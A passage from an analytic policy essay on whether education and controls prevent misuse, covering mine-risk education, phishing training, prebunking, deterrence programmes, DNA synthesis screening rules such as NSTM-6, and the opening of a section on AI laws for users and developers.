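Among adults who had received risk education, 33% had behaved unsafely, compared with 24% of those who had not, but the difference could be due to chance. The survey also did not establish whether the lessons came before or after the encounter with the grenade. The clearest risk factor for adults was working outdoors. Poverty can also make the danger seem worth accepting, as when villagers collect explosives to sell the metal. Landmine Monitor reports that in Chechnya, casualties among people gathering firewood fell when many homes got a gas supply.

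Lessons can also cover the wrong danger. JSI's *Antecedents, Accidents, and Impacts* (2025) draws on interviews with 50 people in Laos who had survived explosions of old bombs. Two-thirds of the adults had known about such bombs before their accidents, and they mostly remembered being told not to touch them. But 63% of the adults' accidents happened when someone lit a fire, often above a bomb nobody had seen. The interviews cannot show whether education reduces accidents, because JSI did not ask uninjured neighbours what they knew.

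A case-control study makes that comparison. Researchers ask casualties whether they had received risk education before the accident, put the same question to similar people who were never hurt, and calculate:

**odds ratio = (taught casualties ÷ untaught casualties) ÷ (taught neighbours ÷ untaught neighbours)**

If 20 of 60 casualties and 30 of 60 neighbours had received lessons on explosive risks, the odds ratio is (20 ÷ 40) ÷ (30 ÷ 30), or 0.5. A ratio below 1 suggests the lessons protect people. In *Measuring the Efficacy of EORE*, the mine-clearance consultant Robert Keeley reports using this method in Cambodia in 2020 and Laos in 2023. Both ratios were below 1, but the Cambodian sample was too small for statistical significance.

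Language could explain part of the Laotian result. JSI found that survivors who spoke Lao fluently were more likely to have received lessons. If people who speak minority languages also do more dangerous farm work, the lessons will look protective even if they have no effect.

Studies that count casualties remain rare. *Explosive ordnance risk education sector mapping and needs analysis* (Torrecilla and Laruelle, 2024) quotes a member of an international aid organisation who said that some programmes had no idea what accidents were happening or who the victims were. A randomised trial in Myanmar should provide better evidence. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Mine Risk Education Becomes a Lifeline*, researchers will measure accidents as well as knowledge and behaviour.

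More studies have examined workplace training, but the evidence is still weak. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes* (2020), a systematic review, found 35 studies that had counted injuries. Seventeen, including four of the eight randomised trials, reported a significant reduction. Most of the successful programmes combined education with other measures or used more active methods than lectures. But 14 of the 35 studies had no comparison group, and the reviewers judged the overall risk of bias to be moderate to high.

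### Fake emails

Phishing is the use of fake messages to steal passwords or install harmful software. Training people to spot it is a closer test of education against misuse than teaching villagers about buried mines, because fraudsters can respond by writing better emails.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month randomised trial in 2023 among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital organisation. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month. If they clicked on the link, the page they saw depended on their group. The control group saw an ordinary error message. The other four groups saw advice that was either general or about the email they had just received, given either as text to read or as questions to answer.

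On average, employees in the training groups clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Click rates depended far more on the email used. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

An attacker may need only one person to click. If 20 employees receive an email and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. Cutting each person's chance to 8.3% lowers the overall chance only to 82%.

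More than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Employees who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later fake email than those who had received interactive training without completing it. This could be a selection effect, since careful people may be more likely both to finish the training and to spot a fake.

Ho and colleagues think that selection is not the whole explanation, because employees who completed a reading session showed no such benefit. This argument has some force, but the employees who completed interactive sessions may have been more careful people, since they had to answer every question, while anyone could complete a reading session by scrolling to the end of a page and clicking a button. A trial that randomly required some employees to finish the training would settle how much of the benefit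 is due to selection.

The hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better. Employees who had taken it recently clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it long before, though this comparison was not randomised. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the researchers recommend spending on technical protection instead, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the genuine website.

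### Prebunking

Another way to protect people from manipulation is "prebunking", which means showing them a common trick before someone uses it on them. A short cartoon might use a harmless example to explain how a false choice between two options works. This is meant to help people recognise the same trick in a political advertisement or a scam.

In 2022 the psychologist Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported an experiment that ran such cartoons as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, people who had seen one were about five percentage points better at identifying the technique in a test question. A later trial on Instagram found a difference of 21 points, which was still present after five months. The researchers showed that video to about 375,000 people, but only 806 answered the quiz, so those who did may have been unusually interested.

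In five experiments with more than 11,000 participants, published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that texts and videos could still help after a month, while the benefit of online games faded faster. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the benefit last longer.

Training can also raise people's test scores by making them more suspicious in general. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed trials of prebunking games and found that players had become more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false. A bank customer who learned the same habit would ignore more scams but also more genuine warnings from the bank. Nearly all these studies test whether people recognise a trick, not whether they lose less money or share fewer falsehoods.

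### Scientists and engineers

A scientist can obstruct a weapons programme by refusing to work for it. After al-Qaeda lost its laboratory in Afghanistan in 2001, its anthrax specialist approached an associate's relative who worked at an Indonesian microbiology institute, but the man refused to cooperate. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, which recounts the episode, describes the group's failure to recruit scientists with access to germ collections as characteristic of the whole programme. Nobody has shown that ethics teaching influenced the man's refusal.

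Refusing to take part matters most when the person is hard to replace. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, and the project went on without him. Reporting can achieve more, since one insider may expose a whole programme, as Vladimir Pasechnik did. Even he did not know for a long time that his work broke a treaty, so teaching scientists what the law forbids could be useful.

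Ethics courses improve what scientists know and how they reason about ethical problems. Logan Watts and colleagues combined 66 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, with about 10,000 participants, and in 2017 reported a moderate average improvement. Most of the studies used tests and made-up cases, in which students risk nothing by giving the right answer, whereas a scientist who reports a real problem may lose a job or a friend.

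The evidence on conduct is less encouraging. Melissa Anderson and colleagues surveyed about 3,200 American scientists and found no consistent link between training in research ethics and less misbehaviour. The survey relied on scientists reporting their own misbehaviour, and those with training might have been better at recognising it. It also dealt mainly with careless or dishonest research, which is a different problem from helping someone build a weapon.

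An experiment from the 1970s suggests that teaching can sometimes change what people do. Arthur Beaman and colleagues taught some students why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency. Two weeks later, each student came across a stranger who seemed to need help. More than 40% of those who had heard the lesson stopped, compared with 25% of the others. The study was small, and stopping to help a stranger takes less courage than reporting an employer. Laboratories could run similar tests, in which a tester makes a suspicious request and sees whether trained staff report it more often than untrained staff. Biologists' codes of conduct also need to be tested in this way.

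### Dissuading possible wrongdoers

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), which began in Los Angeles in 1983, sent police officers into American classrooms to teach children about drugs and how to refuse them. In a 1994 meta-analysis of eight evaluations, Susan Ennett and colleagues found that the lessons improved children's knowledge by about 0.4 standard deviations but reduced drug use by only 0.06. Steven West and Keri O'Neal combined 11 studies in 2004 and found an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

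These results show that a gain in knowledge may be a poor guide to behaviour, but they do not cover the different curriculum that D.A.R.E. has used since 2009.

Frightening people can be worse than doing nothing. "Scared Straight" programmes took young offenders, or children thought likely to offend, into prisons to hear inmates describe life there. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine trials that assigned participants at random or nearly so. In the seven they could combine, young people who had visited a prison had about 1.7 times the odds of offending afterwards compared with those who had not. The trials do not establish why, but the visitors may have admired the inmates or wanted to prove they were not afraid.

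Teenagers who try drugs or steal cars are a poor comparison for someone planning a mass killing. A closer one is people who buy cheap online services that knock a website or a rival gamer offline by flooding them with traffic. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that using them was a crime. Ben Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to increase. This is one comparison between two countries, and something else may have changed in Britain. But the campaign had an advantage over classroom lessons because it gave people already considering the offence a specific fact that many of them may not have known.

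### *The Day After* and the voters

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped, and some conservatives feared, that it would turn the public against the arms race.

Surveys from the weeks around the broadcast found that the film made people think more about nuclear war but changed few opinions on defence policy. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman interviewed the same people before and after it and also found limited effects on policy views. Their method is better than comparing viewers with non-viewers, because people who chose to watch may already have been more worried. Support for a freeze could not rise much further, since polls already showed about 70% of Americans in favour. Weeks of publicity before the broadcast may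 also have influenced people before their first interviews, an effect the study could not measure.

None of these surveys could show how the film affected policy. It seems to have had no short-term effect, since the first of a new group of American nuclear missiles arrived in West Germany three days after the broadcast. It may have had more effect on President Reagan, who saw it in October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated those missiles and their Soviet counterparts.

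Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film moved him, but weak evidence that it changed what he did. Some accounts connect the two events, but Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years, a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed Soviet leaders, and Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

### When publicity teaches the wrong people

A televised warning also reaches people who might want to misuse the technology. On 15 April 1999, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atif, about chemical and biological weapons. He said the group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern in public that they were easy to make. The two men started a weapons programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

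The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that the warning may have come from William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, believed that Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway had sparked the group's interest. Both may have contributed. The memo is fairly good evidence of what Al-Zawahiri believed, because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to give his enemies undeserved credit.

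The warnings also misled him. Publicity had given al-Qaeda an ambition but not the means to achieve it. His first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and the group abandoned its laboratory when American-led forces invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

Research on suicide provides stronger evidence that publicity can cause harm. A 2020 review by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. As with the evidence on pesticides and painkillers, the size of the effect may differ for planned attacks, but the finding supports the general worry about describing methods.

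Those who favour publicising risks reply that secrecy leaves the people who must guard against them uninformed. On 2 October 2001 a Florida doctor, Larry Bush, suspected anthrax in a patient with an unexplained infection, before anyone knew that anthrax was being sent in letters. State laboratory staff who had trained for such an attack helped confirm the diagnosis. Later that month a hospital near Washington sent home Joseph Curseen, a postal worker with anthrax, and he died the next day. Officials had not realised in time that sealed letters could endanger the staff who sorted them.

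If a public education campaign inspires 20% more attempts, it has to reduce the chance of success, or the harm from each success, by at least 17% to avoid increasing total harm. It is more likely to achieve this if it teaches each audience only what that audience can use. Doctors need to recognise the symptoms of anthrax and postal workers need to know what to do with a leaking envelope, but neither group needs to be told that the weapon is cheap or easy to make.

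## The four safeguards in synthetic biology

In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. Until then, governments had tried to prevent the misuse of dangerous viruses mainly by guarding the samples. Now they also had to consider the companies that make DNA to order. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a weapon, so researchers have to judge the safeguards by tests, models and comparisons with other dangerous materials.

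### Why ordered DNA is a chokepoint

The genome of a virus is a string of chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. Public databases contain many genomes in this written form because researchers need them to develop vaccines and tests. To use one in a laboratory, someone has to turn the letters into physical DNA, or the related molecule RNA, and most laboratories order this from a company.

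*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says that nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA. A DNA order also shows what the customer wants, whereas an order for pipettes shows almost nothing about how they will be used. Because long, accurate pieces of DNA are hard to make, only about 200 companies worldwide sell them, roughly 70% of them in the United States, China and the European Union. The essay reports that its writers and their research partners assessed more than 200 other points where governments might intervene and found none as promising.

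Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) are not neutral judges, because *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* sets out a strategy from their own organisation, Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. But their reasoning fits the record of other access controls, which have worked best where a material had few suppliers and no easy substitute.

Synthetic DNA does not fully meet either condition. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that people can obtain or alter pathogens without it. The number of suppliers also rises sharply if shorter pieces of DNA are included. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 known providers, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it.

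### How a company checks an order

Synthesis screening covers both the DNA ordered and the customer ordering it. Software compares the DNA sequence with databases of genes from regulated pathogens and toxins. It also predicts which proteins the DNA could produce and compares those. If there is a worrying match, an expert decides whether the company should fill the order, ask the customer for more information or refuse.

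The company first checks the customer's identity and searches for them on sanctions lists. If the sequence is worrying, it also asks what the customer will use it for and looks for evidence that they do that kind of work, such as an institutional affiliation or a publication record. A university laboratory that orders a gene from a listed virus for vaccine research should pass, perhaps after a phone call. If a stranger orders the same gene and cannot explain why, the company should refuse the order and tell the authorities.

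Harmless germs share many genes with dangerous ones, so the software produces false alarms that experts must spend time checking. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes an early dispute over the expense of this review. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper check in which software alone would compare orders with a prepared list. Critics said this would be less effective than what many companies already did, and the manufacturers soon withdrew the proposal. That November, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members promised expert review.

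Sequence-screening software is now cheap or free, and checking customers is the larger expense. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

AI design tools and newer methods of assembling DNA both weaken screening, so the software needs regular updating and testing.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

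In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. That year an American government advisory board recommended common standards for screening DNA orders and said federally funded researchers should buy only from companies that met them. The government instead published voluntary guidance in 2010. Its officials wanted rules they could update easily, and scientists did not agree on which sequences were dangerous.

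A badly drafted prohibition had already alarmed honest companies. In 2004 Congress banned making the smallpox virus without permission, with a penalty of 25 years to life in prison. But the law's definition of the virus arguably also covered the related virus used as a smallpox vaccine, so DNA manufacturers worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious crime.

The government did not make screening a condition of research funding until 2024, and the change of president then interrupted the policy. The 2024 framework was due to bind federally funded buyers from 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. The replacement came 15 months after that deadline. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who were unsure which rules applied.

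The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027.

| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Condition of federal life-science funding | Condition of federal life-science funding |
| Shortest sequence to check | 200 nucleotides | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
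| Who vouches for the supplier | Nobody | The supplier itself | The government, using screeners that NIST has verified |
| Machines that print DNA | Not covered | Checks on the buyer | Machine must also refuse unauthorised jobs |
| Minimum time to keep records | 8 years | 3 years | 8 years |

Under the new policy, anyone who spends federal life-science money on synthetic DNA or RNA must buy it from a certified "Adherent Supplier". The supplier sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener, a company or system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also check its customers and report flagged orders. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that the health department will publish a list of certified suppliers.

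The same rules cover benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory print its own DNA. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the American security organisation NTI, describes this as one of the policy's main strengths, because a machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Limited offline use is allowed under conditions that NIST approves. But the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it.

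A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise what their staff buy. A supplier that fails to qualify loses federally funded customers, which may seriously hurt a company that sells mostly to universities.

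### The buyers outside the policy

NSTM-6 does not bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals who take no federal research money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Aum Shinrikyo, which bought its chemicals through its own companies, would have been a privately funded buyer.

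Some suppliers will probably screen everyone, because running two systems is awkward. The requirement may also affect suppliers abroad. IFP spoke to a German provider that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. That is a single anecdote about a company that could have lost federally funded customers. A supplier that sells only to private buyers saves money by not screening.

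Two bills in Congress would close this gap:

- **S. 3741**, which the senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen orders and customers.
- **H.R. 10197**, also bipartisan, reached the House of Representatives on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

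Neither bill had passed by 12 November, when NTI urged their sponsors to merge them and aim for a law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them. In July, the House passed a narrower bill on NIST's screening standards (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*).

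The European Commission proposed a stronger law, the Biotech Act, in December 2025. Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union would have to screen, member states would audit these businesses, and fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the Act to be adopted in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, and IFP reports that the government has since named mandatory screening as a priority. China, which has about a third of the companies that sell gene-length DNA, has no national screening policy, although some of its largest manufacturers belong to the IGSC.

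### Inspecting laboratories and testing screeners

Screening does not cover pathogens that laboratories already have in storage. In the United States, laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Registrations must be renewed at least every three years, and inspectors visit before each renewal. Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release.

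The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, showed why a list of approved people is not enough. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have had to assess whether staff are suitable, both before and after hiring them.

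Inspectors can also miss a fault in a procedure. For about a decade, the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax that its staff believed they had killed with radiation, but some of it was alive. Dugway was a registered laboratory, but a private company in Maryland discovered the problem in 2015 when it grew live bacteria from a sample. Nearly 200 laboratories had received the material. This was an accident, but someone could have misused the live samples, which the laboratories had no reason to lock up.

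Laboratories that never register are the equivalent of undeclared nuclear sites. In December 2022 a local code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory with vials labelled with the names of dangerous germs. No federal inspector was due to visit, because nobody had told the government that the warehouse was a laboratory. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory discovered more recently near Las Vegas.

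The programme also covers only the germs on its list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no single American law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety and security outside the programme. Other germs come under a mixture of funding rules, guidance and self-regulation. In July 2026 the White House added a policy on experiments that could make a germ more dangerous, but it does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a hostile country, is involved.

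NSTM-6 replaces self-certification by DNA suppliers with testing. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of worrying sequences and run tests in which it tries to get such sequences past screeners and suppliers. The number of tests it needs depends on how often a screener fails. If a screener misses 10% of dangerous orders, 20 independent tests have an 88% chance of revealing at least one miss. If it misses 1%, 20 tests have an 18% chance, and NIST would need about 300 tests for a 95% chance.

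The tests should also come without warning. A supplier that chooses and pays its own screener may prefer one that raises fewer alarms, just as factories in Gujarat benefited from auditors who reported clean air. Random remeasurement helped to correct that, and surprise orders from NIST could do the same here. NIST may not have the staff, because the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomes the move to verified screening but says NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

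### Warnings from orders, sewage and airports

A suspicious order can serve as a warning before anyone has made a pathogen. The 2010 US guidance advised companies to contact the FBI if they could not resolve a concern. Reporting is awkward for them because customers expect their research to stay confidential. NSTM-6 leaves less of the decision to suppliers. Verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve.

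Almost every flagged order will be a false alarm, as with other warnings about rare events, so the FBI will need a quick way to clear honest scientists. To judge the system, outsiders would need to know how many reports it receives, how long each takes to resolve and how many turn out to be serious.

Sequencing genetic material from sewage or travellers' samples can reveal an attack or a natural outbreak that has already begun. Smruthi Karthikeyan and colleagues reported in 2022 that sewage in San Diego had revealed new variants of the Covid-19 virus up to 14 days before tests on patients did. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began collecting nasal swabs from volunteers at airports in September 2021. Within a few months the programme had found two forms of the Omicron variant before anyone else reported them in the United States, BA.2 by seven days and BA.3 by 43 days.

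The value of these days depends on how fast the disease spreads. If infections double every three days:

**reduction in outbreak size at the time of warning = 2^(days gained ÷ 3)**

An outbreak is about a fifth of the size if officials hear about it a week earlier, and about a twenty-fifth if they hear two weeks earlier. The 43 days of extra warning about BA.3 mattered much less than these figures suggest, because BA.3 never spread widely.

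These results are for a virus that laboratories already knew to look for, and "up to 14 days" is the best case. A newly engineered germ might not match any existing test. Laboratories can instead sequence everything in a sample, but human viruses make up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so this costs far more and may detect a germ only after many people have caught it.

Polio shows that sewage samples give early warning only if laboratories test them promptly. In July 2022, New York State reported that the disease had paralysed a young man in Rockland County. Laboratories tested stored sewage for the virus only after this, and found related virus in a sample taken 25 days before his symptoms began. In London, where laboratories routinely tested sewage for polio, they found the virus in samples from February 2022 onwards, although nobody was paralysed. Health officials announced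 this in June and in August offered a booster to all the city's children aged one to nine. Even with an existing vaccine, the response took about six months from the first sample, partly because a single detection can come from a traveller who was recently vaccinated abroad.

Like BioWatch, these systems detect a germ only after its release, and they cannot by themselves show whether anyone released it on purpose. They also help against natural disease, so the money is not wasted if no attack ever comes.

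### Codes, competitions and mirror life

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are the best-known international attempt to define responsible conduct for biologists. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a global network of science academies completed them in 2021. Under the ten principles, scientists should obey the law, consider how others could misuse their work, take care over what they publish, and train their students. Institutions are meant to adapt the principles into their own codes.

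China and Pakistan had promoted such a code within the Biological Weapons Convention, but the members did not adopt the guidelines at their 2022 review conference. The guidelines are therefore binding only where universities and employers enforce them. There is no good evidence yet on whether scientists who work under such a code refuse dangerous requests or report suspicions more often. A code may still help someone who already has doubts, because it is easier to object to a manager when there is a rule to cite.

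The iGEM competition reaches biologists much earlier. Every year, thousands of students, mostly undergraduates, form teams that engineer organisms to do something useful, such as detect a pollutant. Teams must describe the risks of their project and get permission before they use organisms or genetic parts that are not on an approved list. They may not release modified organisms outside the laboratory. FBI specialists have attended the competition since 2009, so that young biologists know whom to call if something worries them.

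iGEM's safety teaching is better designed than a lecture because students practise safe behaviour on their own projects and can be disqualified for ignoring the rules. But combining teaching with rewards and penalties makes the effect of the teaching hard to measure. A team may behave safely because it understood the risk or because it wanted a medal, and students who volunteer for iGEM may already have been conscientious.

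Mirror life is a rare example of scientists changing their own plans after learning about a danger. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants. They estimated that nobody would be able to make one for at least a decade, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it.

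Some of the scientists who wrote the warning about mirror cells had been working towards making one. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the lead authors, had received a grant to study how to do it and gave up the work. Her decision is more direct evidence of how scientists behave than any survey about ethics courses. But she and her co-authors studied the danger for months and wrote the warning themselves, so a biologist who only reads the article may behave differently.

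Scientists' refusal to work on mirror bacteria may have more effect than Joseph Rotblat's departure from the atomic bomb project, which continued without him. Few laboratories have the necessary skills, and a mirror bacterium has no obvious use that would justify the risk. Individual mirror molecules, however, may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and scientists disagree about how far research on them can go before it becomes a step towards a living cell. The warning about mirror bacteria was also less risky than publicity about anthrax, because no terrorist could make a mirror bacterium in the near future.

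### Is screening worth mandating?

Experts disagree about DNA screening partly because they disagree about who might attack. Epstein and colleagues describe a group who consider screening requirements largely for show, since universities already supervise the scientists who use synthetic DNA. Other sceptics argue that the main obstacle to making a weapon is practical skill rather than access to DNA. On the other side, some people fear that AI will give many more individuals the necessary knowledge. A third group cares less about the size of the threat and wants screening because a single disaster could ruin the DNA industry.

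The argument about university supervision is a better objection to NSTM-6 than to screening in general. The policy directly binds federally funded researchers, who already answer to employers and safety committees and could lose their grants. They are probably among the customers least likely to plan an attack. The policy's value against anyone else depends on suppliers choosing to screen all their customers, as the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes they will. A law that covers every buyer would not have this weakness.

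The argument about skill is reasonable, and it may explain why nobody has yet used synthetic DNA as a weapon. But an attacker also needs material, and controlling it matters more if AI makes the skill easier to acquire. If AI does not, screening will have prevented little, though its cost is modest.

Buyers can also move to less careful companies, and tests of the industry have been discouraging. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies supplied DNA that the researchers thought the companies should have questioned. The IGSC called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This criticism is fair as far as customer checks are concerned, since a stranger might have faced more questions. IFP says that unpublished studies also found screening inadequate, but outsiders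 cannot assess those studies.

IFP replies that screening does not have to be universal. In its model, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly above 50% or 60%. IFP therefore aims for more than 80% by 2030, with 90% of providers able to identify dangerous sequences. As a rough illustration, if 80% of companies screen, each catches 90% of dangerous orders, and customers cannot tell which companies screen, a dangerous order has a 72% chance of being caught.

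To support this, IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one and thieves could not tell which. The comparison suggests that screening can deter, but it overstates how well DNA screening would work. Car thieves steal repeatedly, so police can catch them on a later theft, whereas a biological attacker may need to succeed only once. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. IFP advises against publishing lists of companies that screen, but NSTM-6 requires such a list so that honest researchers know where to buy. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove this conflict.

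A British analysis that IFP cites estimates that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. These figures imply costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million. The costs are easier to estimate than the benefits, which depend on how likely man-made pandemics are and how many of them screening would prevent. If the true benefit were less than about 29% of the estimate, the mandate would cost more than it saved.

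Luca Righetti's estimate of the threat from lone attackers allows another rough check. His central figure was 2,000 expected deaths a year. If a mandate prevented 10% of successful attacks, after allowing for displacement, it would save 200 expected lives a year, or between about 15 and 3,500 across his range. The 10% is an assumption that nobody has tested by measurement.

A screening mandate for all suppliers looks worthwhile on this evidence, mainly because screening is cheap and the possible harm is very large. It would also stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones, which is one reason many manufacturers support it. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), signed by life scientists, technologists and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The case for a mandate weakens if the checks delay ordinary research or if NIST cannot afford to test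 them. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would save lives whether a pandemic began naturally, in a laboratory or through an attack.

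## Laws and inspection for advanced AI

A few companies make the most capable AI models, and many people use them. As with synthetic DNA, legislators can punish people who misuse the product or put duties on the companies that supply it. Most new AI laws put duties on the companies, because criminal law already covers much of what a malicious user might do.

### Laws for users and laws for developers

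Fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tool the offender uses, so a swindler who clones a voice with AI breaks the same laws as one who does an impression. Sexual deepfakes (fake intimate images of real people) needed new laws, because many older laws covered only genuine photographs. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish such images without consent and gave websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has also banned AI systems that generate these images or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

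A criminal law works only if the police can identify the offender and bring them to court. In January 2024 the political consultant Steven Kramer arranged for New Hampshire voters to receive calls imitating President Biden's voice. Investigators soon traced him, and a federal agency fined him $6 million, although a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. If he had made the calls from a country that refused to extradite him, he could have ignored both the fine and the trial.

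Developer laws affect malicious users indirectly, by making companies refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts and protect their models from thieves.

| Who misuses the model | Law for users | Law for developers |
|---|---|---|
| A local customer of an AI company | Can punish the person once police identify them | Can make the company block the request or close the account |
| A gang sheltering abroad | Rarely works without extradition | Works while the gang depends on a regulated company |
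| A foreign government | Almost no effect | No effect if the government has its own model |
| Someone running a downloaded model | Works as it does for other local offenders | Works only before the developer publishes the model |

### What developers must do

The main laws on AI developers apply their strictest rules to models that take a very large amount of computation to train. A developer can estimate that amount before training starts but has to test the model to learn what it can do.

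| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ operations in training | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
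| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Guidance from the European Commission explains that officials can also apply the strictest duties to a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. They may need this power, because a capable model can take much less computation than the threshold assumes. A common estimate is:

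**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text**

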